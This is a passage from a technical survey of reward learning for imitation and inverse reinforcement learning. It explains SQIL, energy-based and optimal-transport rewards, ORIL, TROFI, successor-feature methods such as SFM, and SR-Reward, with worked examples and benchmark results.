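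Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, observed this effect. When they used a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities as the reward, its writing became more predictable and less varied. Their correction compares the fine-tuned model $\pi_s$ with the same model before fine-tuning, $\pi_b$:

$$r=\log\pi_s+k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}.$$

A token that both models give a probability of 0.9 gets no bonus. With $k=\lambda=1$, a token whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.3 during fine-tuning gets a bonus of $0.7\times\ln3\approx0.77$. For writing, the table shows the average of three runs, scored by another language model; for mathematics, it shows the average over six benchmarks. The writing and mathematics columns use different 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

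| Training | Long-form writing | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 83.1 | 44.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning on log-probability | 84.5 | 48.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the corrected reward | 86.3 | 50.2 |

Log-probability alone accounts for most of the gain in mathematics but less than half of the gain in writing, which fits the idea that sharpening suits tasks with one right answer. Each group of training samples also included a reference response from the dataset, so training used information beyond the model's own probabilities.

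The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a separate 2025 proof that token-level fine-tuning is equivalent to inverse Q-learning. It also lists the assumptions behind Li and colleagues' result, including that the training text is close to what an optimal expert would write. That is a strong assumption for web text, where a common error can be more probable than a correct statement that few people write.

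*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the extracted reward is unique because it is the smallest one consistent with the data. In the chain, however, a wrong reward was smaller than the true one. A rule for choosing one reward makes the answer unique, but it adds no evidence about what the writer wanted.

A language model's probabilities may also make a poor reward, even when the training data contain explicit preferences. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares rewards computed from these probabilities with rewards from a separate output layer on the same kind of model. Although both are trained on the same preference data with the same loss, the probability-based rewards generalise worse to unfamiliar data. The paper attributes this to a heavier reliance on superficial features of the tokens, so rewording an answer can change its score even if the meaning stays the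 same.

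## Can similarity to the demonstrations serve as a fixed reward?

Inverting the expert's policy to get a reward requires an assumption about state values that we cannot test from the data. A simpler approach is to score each state-action pair by how closely it resembles the expert's data, freeze the scores, and train a policy on them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward is decoupled because the policy being trained does not affect the scores.

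### One for the expert, zero for everything else

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses the simplest possible score. Its method, soft Q imitation learning, makes three changes to a standard algorithm.

1. Fill the learner's stored experience with the demonstrations, each with a reward of 1.
2. Run the current policy in the environment and store its transitions with a reward of 0.
3. Draw half of each training batch from each source, and adjust $Q$ to reduce the squared error $\left(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma V(s')\right)^2$.

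TD learning spreads the reward to actions that lead back to demonstrated states. On the three-state chain, with these labels and no entropy bonus, moving right is worth 10 everywhere. Moving left is worth 9, because a learner that strays can soon resume earning 1 per step. Cloning has no incentive to return. Reddy and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game by starting the learner at right angles to the track, a position missing from the demonstrations. SQIL scored 375, cloning −45 and the expert 480. From the usual start, SQIL and cloning both came close to the expert's 704.

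However, SQIL needs to interact with the environment during training. In a spacecraft-landing game, it succeeded 89% of the time from unfamiliar starting positions, but only 12% when trained on demonstrations alone.

Its average reward for expert-like behavior also changes during training, because the learner stores more expert-like transitions with a reward of 0 as it improves. In a balanced batch, the average reward of a state-action pair is the expert's share of its appearances, the same ratio that GAIL's best discriminator outputs. This average falls to one half when the learner matches the expert. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had converged.

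### Prediction error and energy

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, compute a score that really is fixed. They create a neural network $f$ with random weights and never train it. A second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce its outputs on the expert's state-action pairs. Elsewhere the second network has had no practice, so its errors tend to be larger. The reward is

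$$r(s,a)=\exp\left(-\sigma\,\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\|^2\right).$$

With $\sigma=10$, a squared error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.90, and an error of 0.3 gives 0.05.

Fitting this reward requires only demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues then trained the policy online for up to 5 million steps. With four demonstrations per task, the method matched GAIL on Hopper but scored lower on HalfCheetah (3,072 against 4,516). Its results varied much less than GAIL's. On Walker2d, it averaged 4,481 with a standard deviation of 21, while GAIL averaged 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848.

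A fixed score gives little guidance far from the data. On HalfCheetah and a four-legged ant, Wang and colleagues had to start from a cloned policy, whereas GAIL could start from a random one. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that their method also does worse when expert data are sparse. A successor, *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025), encourages early exploration by modelling the learner's behaviour as well as the expert's, so the reward again depends on the learner.

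Liu, He and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, estimate how often the expert visits each pair. They write the expert's normalised occupancy as $e^{-E(s,a)}/Z$, where $E$ is called the energy and is low for common pairs. The total $Z$ is hard to compute, but the slope of $E$ does not depend on it, and a network can learn the slope by removing noise. Training takes an expert pair $x$, adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to get $y$, and minimises

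$$\left\|x-y+\sigma^2\nabla E(y)\right\|^2.$$

A step of $-\sigma^2\nabla E(y)$ from the noisy pair $y$ should lead back to the original pair. The frozen reward is $-E$, up to a linear rescaling. Apart from constants, the KL divergence from the expert's occupancy is at most the learner's average energy minus its policy entropy. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning on $-E$ therefore lowers an upper bound on this divergence.

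This method also trained its policies online. With four demonstrations from a weak expert, it beat GAIL, AIRL and random expert distillation on four of five tasks, but with stronger experts it scored 2,402 on Hopper against 3,118 for GAIL. Liu and colleagues found that a half-trained energy network could be a better reward than a fully trained one, because its scores were smoother and gave the learner more guidance in states away from the data.

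Diffusion models also learn by removing noise, and newer methods build on this connection. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) learns energies at several noise levels from the expert's state transitions, without needing actions. These energies stay fixed, but the learner moves to the next level's energy once its average return is high enough. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) criticises both energy methods for learning the reward and the policy in separate stages, when the denoising process could provide both. Diffusion-based methods can still be adversarial, as in *SD2AIL* (2025), which puts the model's denoising error inside a GAIL-style discriminator.

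### Matching whole trajectories

A robot that froze in one expert-like pose could keep collecting a high score from any of these fixed rewards. Optimal transport avoids this by comparing complete trajectories. It treats each trajectory as a pile of sand spread equally over its states, and finds the cheapest way to move one pile onto the other. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, turn the moving costs into rewards. If $c$ is the distance between two states and $\mu^*_{t,t'}$ is the amount of sand that the cheapest plan moves between them, the reward for the learner's state at time $t$ is

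$$r(s_t)=-\sum_{t'}c(s_t,s^E_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

Suppose the expert visits positions 0 and 10 on a line, and a recorded trajectory visits 2 and 9. Each state holds half the sand. If an amount $m$ moves from 2 to 0, the rest of the plan follows, and the total cost is

$$2m+8\left(\tfrac12-m\right)+9\left(\tfrac12-m\right)+m=8.5-14m.$$

The optimal plan has $m=\tfrac12$, which matches 2 with 0 and 9 with 10. For a second trajectory that visits 2 and 0, the cost is $4+4m$, so the optimal plan has $m=0$ and matches 2 with 10.

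| Trajectory | Position | Matched with | Distance | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| First | 9 | 10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 10 | 8 | −4 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second trajectory never gets near 10, so it gets a lower reward. But position 2 now has two different rewards, which depend on the rest of the trajectory.

The full method, optimal transport reward labelling (OTR), needs at least one demonstration and a pool of trajectories without rewards. It computes a transport plan for each trajectory in the pool and passes the costs through an exponential to keep the rewards in a suitable range. Any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the labelled data. Labelling requires no interaction with the environment, and took about a minute for a million transitions. Over nine locomotion datasets, the same offline algorithm scored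 a total of 685.5 with OTR rewards from one demonstration and 692.4 with the true reward. However, Luo and colleagues used the true reward to choose the demonstration, taking the best episode in each dataset.

OTR also ignores order, so a trajectory that visits 9 and then 2 gets the same rewards as one that visits 2 and then 9. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies from 2024. TemporalOT, an online method, allows matches only between similar times and compares short windows instead of single states. AILOT compares pairs of states a few steps apart, in a learned feature space, to capture where the agent is heading. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a poor distance measure or weak time alignment can still produce misleading rewards. In the example, distance along the line would be a poor measure if a wall stood between 9 and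 10.

### A classifier trained once

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, learn the measure of similarity from data. Their method, offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), takes the same two kinds of data as OTR and trains a classifier $R$ to tell expert states from states in the unlabelled pool:

$$\min_R\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log R(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[-\log(1-R(s))].$$

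This is GAIL's discriminator with a fixed pool of data in place of the learner's samples. After training, $R$ labels all the data, and an offline algorithm learns the policy.

The pool may contain good behaviour, which the classifier learns to score lower. Suppose a quarter of the pool is as good as the demonstrations. A state that only successful episodes reach is then four times as common in the demonstrations as in the pool, so the best classifier gives it $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$. A large network can do worse if it memorises the demonstrations and gives everything else 0. ORIL usually corrects for this with positive-unlabelled learning, which estimates the loss on the bad part of the pool by subtracting the good part's share from the pool's total loss. It estimates that share from the demonstrations. In the example, this raises the state's score to 1. Żołna and colleagues also distort the training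 inputs and fit the classifier on only half the pool.

On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, ORIL's returns were 20% to 100% higher than cloning's. On the sliding task it scored 214, compared with 181 for cloning the demonstrations and 312 for the true reward. Żołna and colleagues also tried SQIL's labels offline, which assign 1 to every demonstration and 0 to the whole pool. That scored 58, so the classifier's ability to recognise good behaviour in the pool mattered a great deal.

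### Rankings instead of an expert

Game studios have recordings of many players but may not know which of them, if any, played optimally. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, therefore replace the demonstrations with a ranking of some of the trajectories. For each pair in which trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$, they minimise

$$-\log\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the total learned rewards of the two trajectories. Totals of 1 and 3 give the correct order a probability of 0.88. In practice the method compares shorter segments of the trajectories. It then labels the whole pool and trains a policy offline.

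TROFI learns its reward from ranked trajectories rather than from similarity to demonstrations, so the reward can in principle favour behaviour better than any in the data. Over 12 locomotion datasets, TROFI scored a total of 1,017, against 992 for the true reward and 806 for ORIL. On some of them, ranking 5% of the trajectories was enough. However, the rankings came from true returns, and people would make more mistakes. To simulate such mistakes, Sestini and colleagues shuffled a fifth of the ranking in one dataset, which lowered the score only from 92.5 to 90.0. On a set of robot-hand tasks, TROFI totalled 128, against 707 for cloning. The true reward totalled only 124, which suggests that the offline algorithm caused TROFI's low score.

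### Habits and goals

Similarity scores depend on where the expert went, not on why it went there. Suppose the expert on the chain waits in A for ten steps, pressing left, before setting off for C. The wait doesn't help with the task, but it raises A's share of the expert's occupancy to 69%, with 3% for B and 28% for C. With the log of these shares as the reward, going straight to C earns −13.7, the expert's behaviour earns −7.2, and staying in A forever earns −3.8, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

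Liu and colleagues saw something similar with an energy reward on states alone. Their agent moved back and forth near its starting point until they added a bonus for making progress. To reproduce both the wait and the journey, the reward for a state would have to fall as the learner visited it more, which a fixed score cannot do. Optimal transport would penalise staying in A, because some of the learner's visits would have to be moved to C to match the demonstrations, but it would also penalise a learner that skipped the wait.

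Comparing good behaviour with worse behaviour helps if both include the habit. If the trajectories in ORIL's pool also begin with a wait, the classifier cannot use the wait to recognise the expert. One version of ORIL enforces this by training the classifier not to tell expert episodes from the pool by their first ten observations, before anything meaningful has happened. In TROFI, a habit that is equally common in both trajectories adds the same amount to each total and cancels out. A habit that only the better players have will still earn a reward.

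How much this matters depends on the task. SR-Reward, by Azad and colleagues, also scores behaviour by how often the expert does it. They expect frequent features to capture essential parts of expertise. That is plausible for a running robot, since nearly every step contributes to the goal, but less so for a driver who always stops for coffee, since the stop doesn't help the driver reach the destination.

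Copying the expert's habits may be acceptable if the aim is only to imitate. Wang and colleagues argue this with a thought experiment in which the expert always takes the same action in a given state. If the reward is 1 for that action and 0 for any other, the best policy is an exact copy of the expert. The waiting expert violates this assumption because it presses both left and right in A. Both actions then earn 1, so staying in A forever scores as well as reaching C. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is the same for every action if the expert randomizes over all of them, but reply that cloning would work anyway with unlimited data.

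Their argument also assumes that the environment stays the same, since rewarding the expert's actions fails on the rewired chain, just as cloning them does.

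## How can successor features replace the adversary?

Unlike a fixed similarity score, an adversarial reward changes with the learner's behavior, but it needs a second network to find where the learner and the expert differ. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this network is unnecessary, because the weights that best distinguish the expert from the learner are the expert's discounted feature totals minus the learner's. Successor features make it possible to estimate these totals with TD learning, even as the learner's policy changes.

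### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that follow it. This description is the successor representation (SR). For a policy $\pi$, it is a table of expected discounted visits to each state $j$ from each starting state $s$:

$$M^\pi(s,j)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=j\}\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right].$$

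The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{s_t=j\}$ is 1 if the agent is in state $j$ at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. On the three-state chain, the expert always goes right and stays in C once it gets there, which gives the following table.

| Starting state | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The value of a starting state is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward for the corresponding state. With the true reward (0, 0, 1), the values are 8.1, 9 and 10, as before. If the reward were for being in B instead, the same table would give 0.9, 1 and 0 without further learning.

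The table satisfies a Bellman equation in which the indicator takes the place of the reward:

$$M^\pi(s,j)=\mathbb{1}\{s=j\}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[M^\pi(s',j)\right].$$

Row A, for instance, is $(1,0,0)+0.9\times(0,1,9)=(1,\,0.9,\,8.1)$. TD learning can therefore build the table from single transitions, with no rewards in the data.

### From states to features

A table with a row and a column for every state is impractical for a robot. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count features instead. Let $\phi_t$ be the feature vector $\phi(s,a,s')$ for the step at time $t$. The successor features of a state-action pair are

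$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_0+\gamma\phi_1+\gamma^2\phi_2+\dots\,\middle|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\right],$$

and they have their own Bellman equation:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

If the reward is $\phi\cdot w$, the weights come out of the sum, as they do for feature expectations, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

On the chain, with one feature per state, the successor features for going left from B and then following the expert are $(0,1,0)+0.9\times(1,0.9,8.1)=(0.9,\,1.81,\,7.29)$. Their inner product with the true reward is 7.29, the Q-value found earlier for that move. If a reward is not exactly linear in the features, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) suggest fitting the weights by least squares in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

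Barreto and colleagues wanted to reuse knowledge when the goal changes but the environment does not, as when an animal that was hungry becomes thirsty. However, successor features evaluate only the policy they were learned for, and a new reward usually calls for a new policy with its own successor features. If the reward on the chain is 1 for each step in A, the expert's successor features give both actions in C a value of zero, because the expert never gets back to A. An agent that turned round and stayed in A would earn 8.1.

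Averaged over the starting states, successor features are the feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng's method matches.

### Feature expectations from a batch

Abbeel and Ng estimated feature expectations by simulating each candidate policy. Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011), in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced the simulations with a least-squares form of TD learning called LSTD-μ. Let each row of $X$ describe a recorded state-action pair, and let each row of $X'$ describe the next state together with the action the candidate policy would take there. Let $\Phi$ hold the reward features. The method solves for all the feature expectations at once:

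$$\Xi=\left(X^\top(X-\gamma X')\right)^{-1}X^\top\Phi,\qquad \hat\mu(s,a)=\Xi^\top x(s,a).$$

If we use one indicator for each of the expert's three moves on the chain, $X$ is the identity matrix and the formula returns the successor table exactly. If we add indicators for the three leftward moves, which are not in the data, the matrix that the formula inverts gets rows of zeros and has no inverse. LSTD-μ can then evaluate the expert but not a policy that ever goes left.

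*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) introduced SCIRL, a method that avoids evaluating any policy except the expert's. SCIRL looks for reward weights under which the expert's action has a higher Q-value than any other action in each recorded state. This is a classification problem, so there is no reinforcement learning loop. SCIRL still needs the successor features of actions the expert never took. When only expert data are available, Klein and colleagues assume that a wrong action delays the expert by one step, which multiplies the expert's successor feature vector by $\gamma$. For going left from B, this gives (0, 0.9, 8.1) instead of (0.9, 1.81, 7.29).

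If the expert's action on the chain must score at least 1 higher than any other action, the smallest weights that satisfy these conditions are about (0.15, 0.13, 1.20). These weights are proportional to the expert's visits from A, and they make C the best state.

Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL on a simulated three-lane highway. With about 100 expert transitions, the optimal policy for the reward it learned did nearly as well as the expert. A plain classifier trained on 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten. However, their performance guarantee does not cover the delay assumption, and optimising a policy for the learned reward still requires a simulator or broader data.

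*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) returns to Abbeel and Ng's loop but runs it without interacting with the environment, using a neural network called a deep successor feature network to estimate the feature expectations.

1. Train an imitation network to predict both the expert's action and the next state. Its hidden layers supply the features, and its action predictions supply the first policy.
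2. Estimate the current policy's successor features by TD learning on the expert's transitions.
3. Find the weights that separate the expert from all the policies so far.
4. Train a new policy on those weights, and return to step 2.

The first policy has to be close to the expert's because the TD target in step 2 contains the successor features of the action the candidate policy would take next. If the expert never took that action, the network has to extrapolate those features.

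Lee and colleagues applied the method to records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis, to infer what doctors were aiming for when they chose among five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The method and two older ones, LSTD-μ and SCIRL, all started from the same imitation network, whose preferred dose matched the doctors' in 80% of test cases. The final policy matched in 79% of cases, compared with 39% for LSTD-μ and 36% for SCIRL. The older methods therefore lost about half of the agreement they started with, but the match rate gives no reason to prefer the new method's learned reward to cloning.

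The method adds a learned reward, which penalised withholding the drug from patients with low blood pressure, a high heart rate or few platelets. Clinical experts found this pattern sensible. But the method did not converge without the imitation network, and Lee and colleagues warn that a fully offline loop can diverge because it never tests a policy in the real world.

### The worst-case reward in closed form

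Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, kept the comparison with the learner but removed the search for a reward. Let $\hat\psi^E$ and $\hat\psi^\pi$ be the successor features of the expert and the learner, averaged over starting states. If the true reward is linear in the features, with a weight vector of length at most $B$, the learner's shortfall is at most

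$$\max_{\|w\|\le B}\ (\hat\psi^E-\hat\psi^\pi)\cdot w\;=\;B\,\|\hat\psi^E-\hat\psi^\pi\|.$$

An inner product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The worst-case weights therefore point along the difference, and the implied reward is proportional to

$$r(s)=\phi(s)\cdot(\hat\psi^E-\hat\psi^\pi).$$

For a learner that always goes left on the chain, this difference is the reward that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm found in its first round. Successor Feature Matching (SFM) recomputes the difference as the learner changes.

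This also removes the cycling seen in the one-decision example. Suppose each action leads to its own state, and the expert picks action 1 80% of the time while the learner picks it 50% of the time. The difference is (0.3, −0.3), and a gradient step of size 0.1 raises the learner's probability to 56%. The difference shrinks to (0.24, −0.24), so the next step is smaller. After ten steps the learner is at about 77%, and it settles at 80%. In the adversarial version, the reward kept growing until the learner reached the target, and then pushed the learner past it. SFM avoids this because, with exact estimates, its policy update is ordinary gradient descent on $\tfrac12\|\hat\psi^E-\hat\psi^\pi\|^2$, with no adversary to train.

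### Estimating the difference and updating the policy

SFM computes the expert's half of the difference by summing the discounted features of the recorded states in each demonstration, then averaging these sums over all the demonstrations. If the features depend only on the state, SFM doesn't need the expert's actions, so the demonstrations could come from video or motion capture.

The learner's half is harder. Adding up features along fresh runs gives noisy estimates when the discount factor is close to 1. SFM instead trains a network for $\psi^\pi$ by TD learning on stored experience, and estimates the starting value from transitions anywhere in the store:

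$$\hat\psi^\pi=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')}\left[\psi^\pi(s,a)-\gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',a')\right],\qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\ a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

Along a run, the term subtracted at one step cancels the term added at the next, so only the starting term remains. IQ-Learn uses the same identity for its starting-state values. The transitions can come from other policies. For example, if the store contains only an old policy's steps from A back to A, the formula for the expert's policy still gives the correct result, $10\times(1-0.9)\times(1,0.9,8.1)$.

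The cancellation requires later transitions to count for less, as they do in an occupancy measure, but the published algorithm just samples batches from the store. If it samples evenly from a 1,000-step run of the expert on the chain, the estimate is about (0.01, 0.01, 9.98) instead of (1, 0.9, 8.1), and a learner that already matches the expert would appear to spend too long in C. The bias should be smaller in tasks such as walking, where similar states recur throughout an episode.

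The policy update uses the same network. Let $\hat w$ be the estimated difference. The learner's Q-value under the implied reward is $\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot\hat w$, and the gradient for a random policy with parameters $\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot\hat w\right].$$

The learner becomes more likely to take actions that lead to features it has too little of. When $\hat w$ changes, every Q-value changes immediately, whereas GAIL's value function adjusts to a new reward gradually, through repeated TD updates. The successor features still need updating each time the policy changes.

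They also have to adjust as the features change, because SFM learns the features during the same training. In the main version, one network turns a state into 128 features, and a second predicts the next state from those features and the action. The bound on the learner's shortfall applies only to rewards that the features can express. Suppose the only features on the chain are "in A" and "not in A". A learner that goes to C and then alternates between B and C has the same totals as the expert, (1, 9), but earns 4.3 instead of 8.1. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally guarantee that the features are good enough without knowing the true reward.

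### Ten tasks, one demonstration

Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which simulated two-legged and four-legged robots run, walk, stand, jump or flip. Each learner had one demonstration and 1 million simulator steps, and each result is an average over ten random seeds. All episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so no method could gain from a reward that favours longer or shorter episodes.

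SFM, GAIfO and moment matching used only the states from the expert's demonstrations. GAIfO is a version of GAIL that evaluates pairs of consecutive states, and moment matching here used a discriminator on single states. Both used a gradient penalty and an optimistic optimiser for stability, while SFM used neither. The table shows the average return over the ten tasks with two policy optimisers, TD7 and its weaker predecessor TD3.

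| Method | With TD7 | With TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFM | 810 | 793 |
| GAIfO | 676 | 562 |
| Moment matching | 624 | 420 |

With each task rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, SFM's average score was 16% higher than its competitors'. It had the best return on six tasks. Its largest gains were on the four-legged robot, where it scored 672 (standard deviation 66) on the running task, compared with 434 and 347 for moment matching. On the two-legged cheetah's running task, SFM scored 649, below three adversarial methods that scored between 748 and 782.

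The switch to TD3 lowered average return by 2% for SFM, 17% for GAIfO and 33% for moment matching. This supports the claim that a closed-form reward is easier to train against. However, Jain and colleagues wrote their own version of GAIfO and modified moment matching to work without actions, so others might tune these two methods better.

The two methods that used the expert's actions did worst, with behavioural cloning averaging 139 and IQ-Learn 122. In its original paper, IQ-Learn nearly matched the expert on a simulated humanoid after training on one demonstration. Differences in tasks and tuning could explain part of that gap, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between optimisers.

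The choice of features mattered more than the choice of optimiser. Features trained to predict the next state gave the average of 810, compared with 731 for features trained adversarially and 707 for features trained to reconstruct the state. Three other kinds, including random features, gave about 550, which is below GAIfO. Jain and colleagues compared the features by true return, which someone with only demonstrations could not do.

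### The learner's share of the reward

SFM is not an offline method. The estimator accepts transitions from any policy, but the network for $\psi^\pi$ must predict what follows the learner's own actions, and expert data alone cannot correct a wrong prediction. Lee and colleagues' method had the same weakness, which they managed only by starting close to the expert. Online, the learner can try an action and see what follows, but it must first find the expert's states. Jain and colleagues say SFM does not solve this exploration problem.

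SFM also does not produce a reward that anyone can save and reuse. In the one-decision example, a learner that picks action 1 in 90% of cases gets weights of (−0.1, 0.1), with signs opposite to those for a learner that picks it in 50%. Once the learner matches the expert, the weights are zero and every state earns the same reward, as also happened with GAIL. The closed form removes the need to train an adversary, but the reward still depends on the learner as much as an adversary's would. Chen and colleagues accordingly list SFM among methods that change how the policy is found, whereas their own method learns the reward in separate stages.

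A decoupled reward has to leave out the learner's term in the difference between expert and learner successor features. SR-Reward therefore scores each state-action pair using only the size of the expert's successor vector.

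## How does SR-Reward turn expert visits into a reward?

SR-Reward, by Azad and colleagues, learns successor features only for the expert, because a fixed dataset records the expert's next action but may not show what follows a new policy's actions. It turns these features into a reward that is meant to be higher for state-action pairs the expert visits often.

### From a state and an action to a number

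An encoder network with layers of 256 and 128 units turns the state into 128 features, $\phi(s)$. The features cannot be negative, and the method rescales them to add up to 1. It then attaches the action, unprocessed, to the end of the list:

$$\phi(s,a)=\begin{pmatrix}\phi(s)\\ a\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a robot, the action is a list of motor commands. A second network takes the combined vector and outputs a successor vector $M(s,a)$ of the same length. Each entry estimates the discounted total of one feature, or one motor command, from this pair onwards with the expert in control. The reward is the ordinary length of this vector, its L2 norm:

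$$r(s,a)=\|M(s,a)\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i M_i(s,a)^2}.$$

The idea comes from research on exploration. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2018) linked the norm of a state's successor vector to how many times an agent has visited that state. Azad and colleagues reason that if an expert produced the data, the norm should show how often the expert visits each state-action pair.

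### The four losses

Each training example is a tuple $(s,a,s',a')$ from the demonstrations. Ordinary offline datasets stop at $s'$, so the only change to the data is to store the next action too. The first loss is the Bellman equation for successor features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|M(s,a)-\big(\phi(s,a)+\gamma M(s',a')\big)\right\|^2\right].$$

Training holds the target in the inner brackets fixed, so it cannot reduce this loss by changing the features in the target. Machado and colleagues took a similar precaution because a network that sets every feature to zero satisfies the equation.

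The encoder therefore needs another reason to learn useful features. The second loss asks a small predictor network to work out the next state's features from the current features and the action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Prediction}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\phi(s')-\text{Pred}(\phi(s),a)\right\|^2\right].$$

Machado and colleagues used a similar task, in which their network predicted the next screen of an Atari game. Without it, the network's average score on Montezuma's Revenge fell from 1,395 to 100. Predicting features is less demanding than predicting screens, because an encoder that gave every state the same features would make the next ones trivial to predict. However, the reward that Azad and colleagues learned in a toy maze varies with position, which suggests that their encoder did not do this.

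The third loss penalises rewards above 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Magnitude}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(r(s,a)-1,\,0)^2\right].$$

Azad and colleagues added it because it stabilised training. The fourth loss lowers the reward for slightly altered copies of the expert's data, which they call negative samples. Training minimises the unweighted sum of all four losses.

### Why the reward is decoupled

None of the four losses contains the learner's policy. Their states and actions come from the demonstrations, sometimes with random noise added, so the learner's behavior cannot change the reward. This removes the feedback that can cause adversarial training to cycle. It also means the Bellman loss never uses an action from outside the data.

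Azad and colleagues describe their published code as a reward module that users can train independently and combine with most reinforcement learning algorithms. In their experiments, however, they trained the reward networks alone for 10,000 steps and then alongside the policy. During that second phase, the reward can still change while the learner is estimating its value function, as in GAIL, though it does not change in response to the learner. Finishing the reward training before starting the policy training would prevent these changes.

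### Lowering the reward around the demonstrations

Negative sampling shows the network pairs just outside the data, so that it does not assign them high rewards that would attract the policy.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to a recorded state and action, giving $\tilde s$ and $\tilde a$.
2. Encode the noisy state and measure the distance $d$ between the noisy pair and the original, which is the L2 norm of the difference between their combined vectors of features and actions.
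3. Turn the distance into a decay factor between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha=e^{-d/\sigma^2}.$$

4. Train the reward of the noisy pair towards that fraction of the original reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Neg.Sample}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r(\tilde s,\tilde a)-\alpha\, r(s,a)\big)^2\right].$$

With $\sigma=0.3$, a noisy pair at a distance of 0.05 should get 57% of the expert's reward, and one at a distance of 0.2 should get 11%. With a larger $\sigma$, the reward falls more slowly with distance.

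A noisy pair might match something the expert does elsewhere, and the loss would then lower a reward that should be high. Azad and colleagues consider this unlikely because demonstrations fill only a tiny part of a high-dimensional space. They adapted the technique from VINS, a 2020 method by Luo, Xu and Ma that lowers a value function by that distance. SR-Reward lowers the reward instead, so any value function trained on that reward also becomes more conservative.

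Azad and colleagues call the decay a Gaussian in one passage and an exponential kernel in another. "Exponential" is correct, because the formula does not square the distance as a Gaussian would. The difference is large close to the data. At a distance of 0.03 with $\sigma=0.3$, the formula gives 0.72, while squaring the distance would give 0.99.

The strength of the decay also depends on the task. Azad and colleagues recommend setting $\beta$ to the median standard deviation of the components of the recorded states and actions, and $\sigma$ to between three and seven times $\beta$. But the formula divides by $\sigma^2$, so multiplying both settings by ten changes the result. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, illustrates this for two tasks where $\sigma$ is three times $\beta$. Noise on $n$ motor commands moves the action a distance of about $\beta\sqrt n$. On HalfCheetah,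 with six commands, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=3$, the distance is 2.4 and the decay factor is 0.76, so a typical noisy pair loses about a quarter of its reward. On a door-opening task for a robotic hand, with 28 commands, $\beta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the distance is 0.53 and the factor is 0.003, so the pair loses nearly all of its reward. Any change in the state features would lower both decay factors further.

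### Tests of negative sampling

Azad and colleagues checked the reward visually in the toy maze, where the expert starts near the bottom right and travels anticlockwise to a goal near the centre. They trained the reward on ten demonstrations, with and without negative samples, and plotted it across the maze for moves up, down, left and right. Without negative samples, the reward was high in places the expert never went, and adding them made it much lower there. The reward for moving left was highest along the upper part of the route, where the expert moves left.

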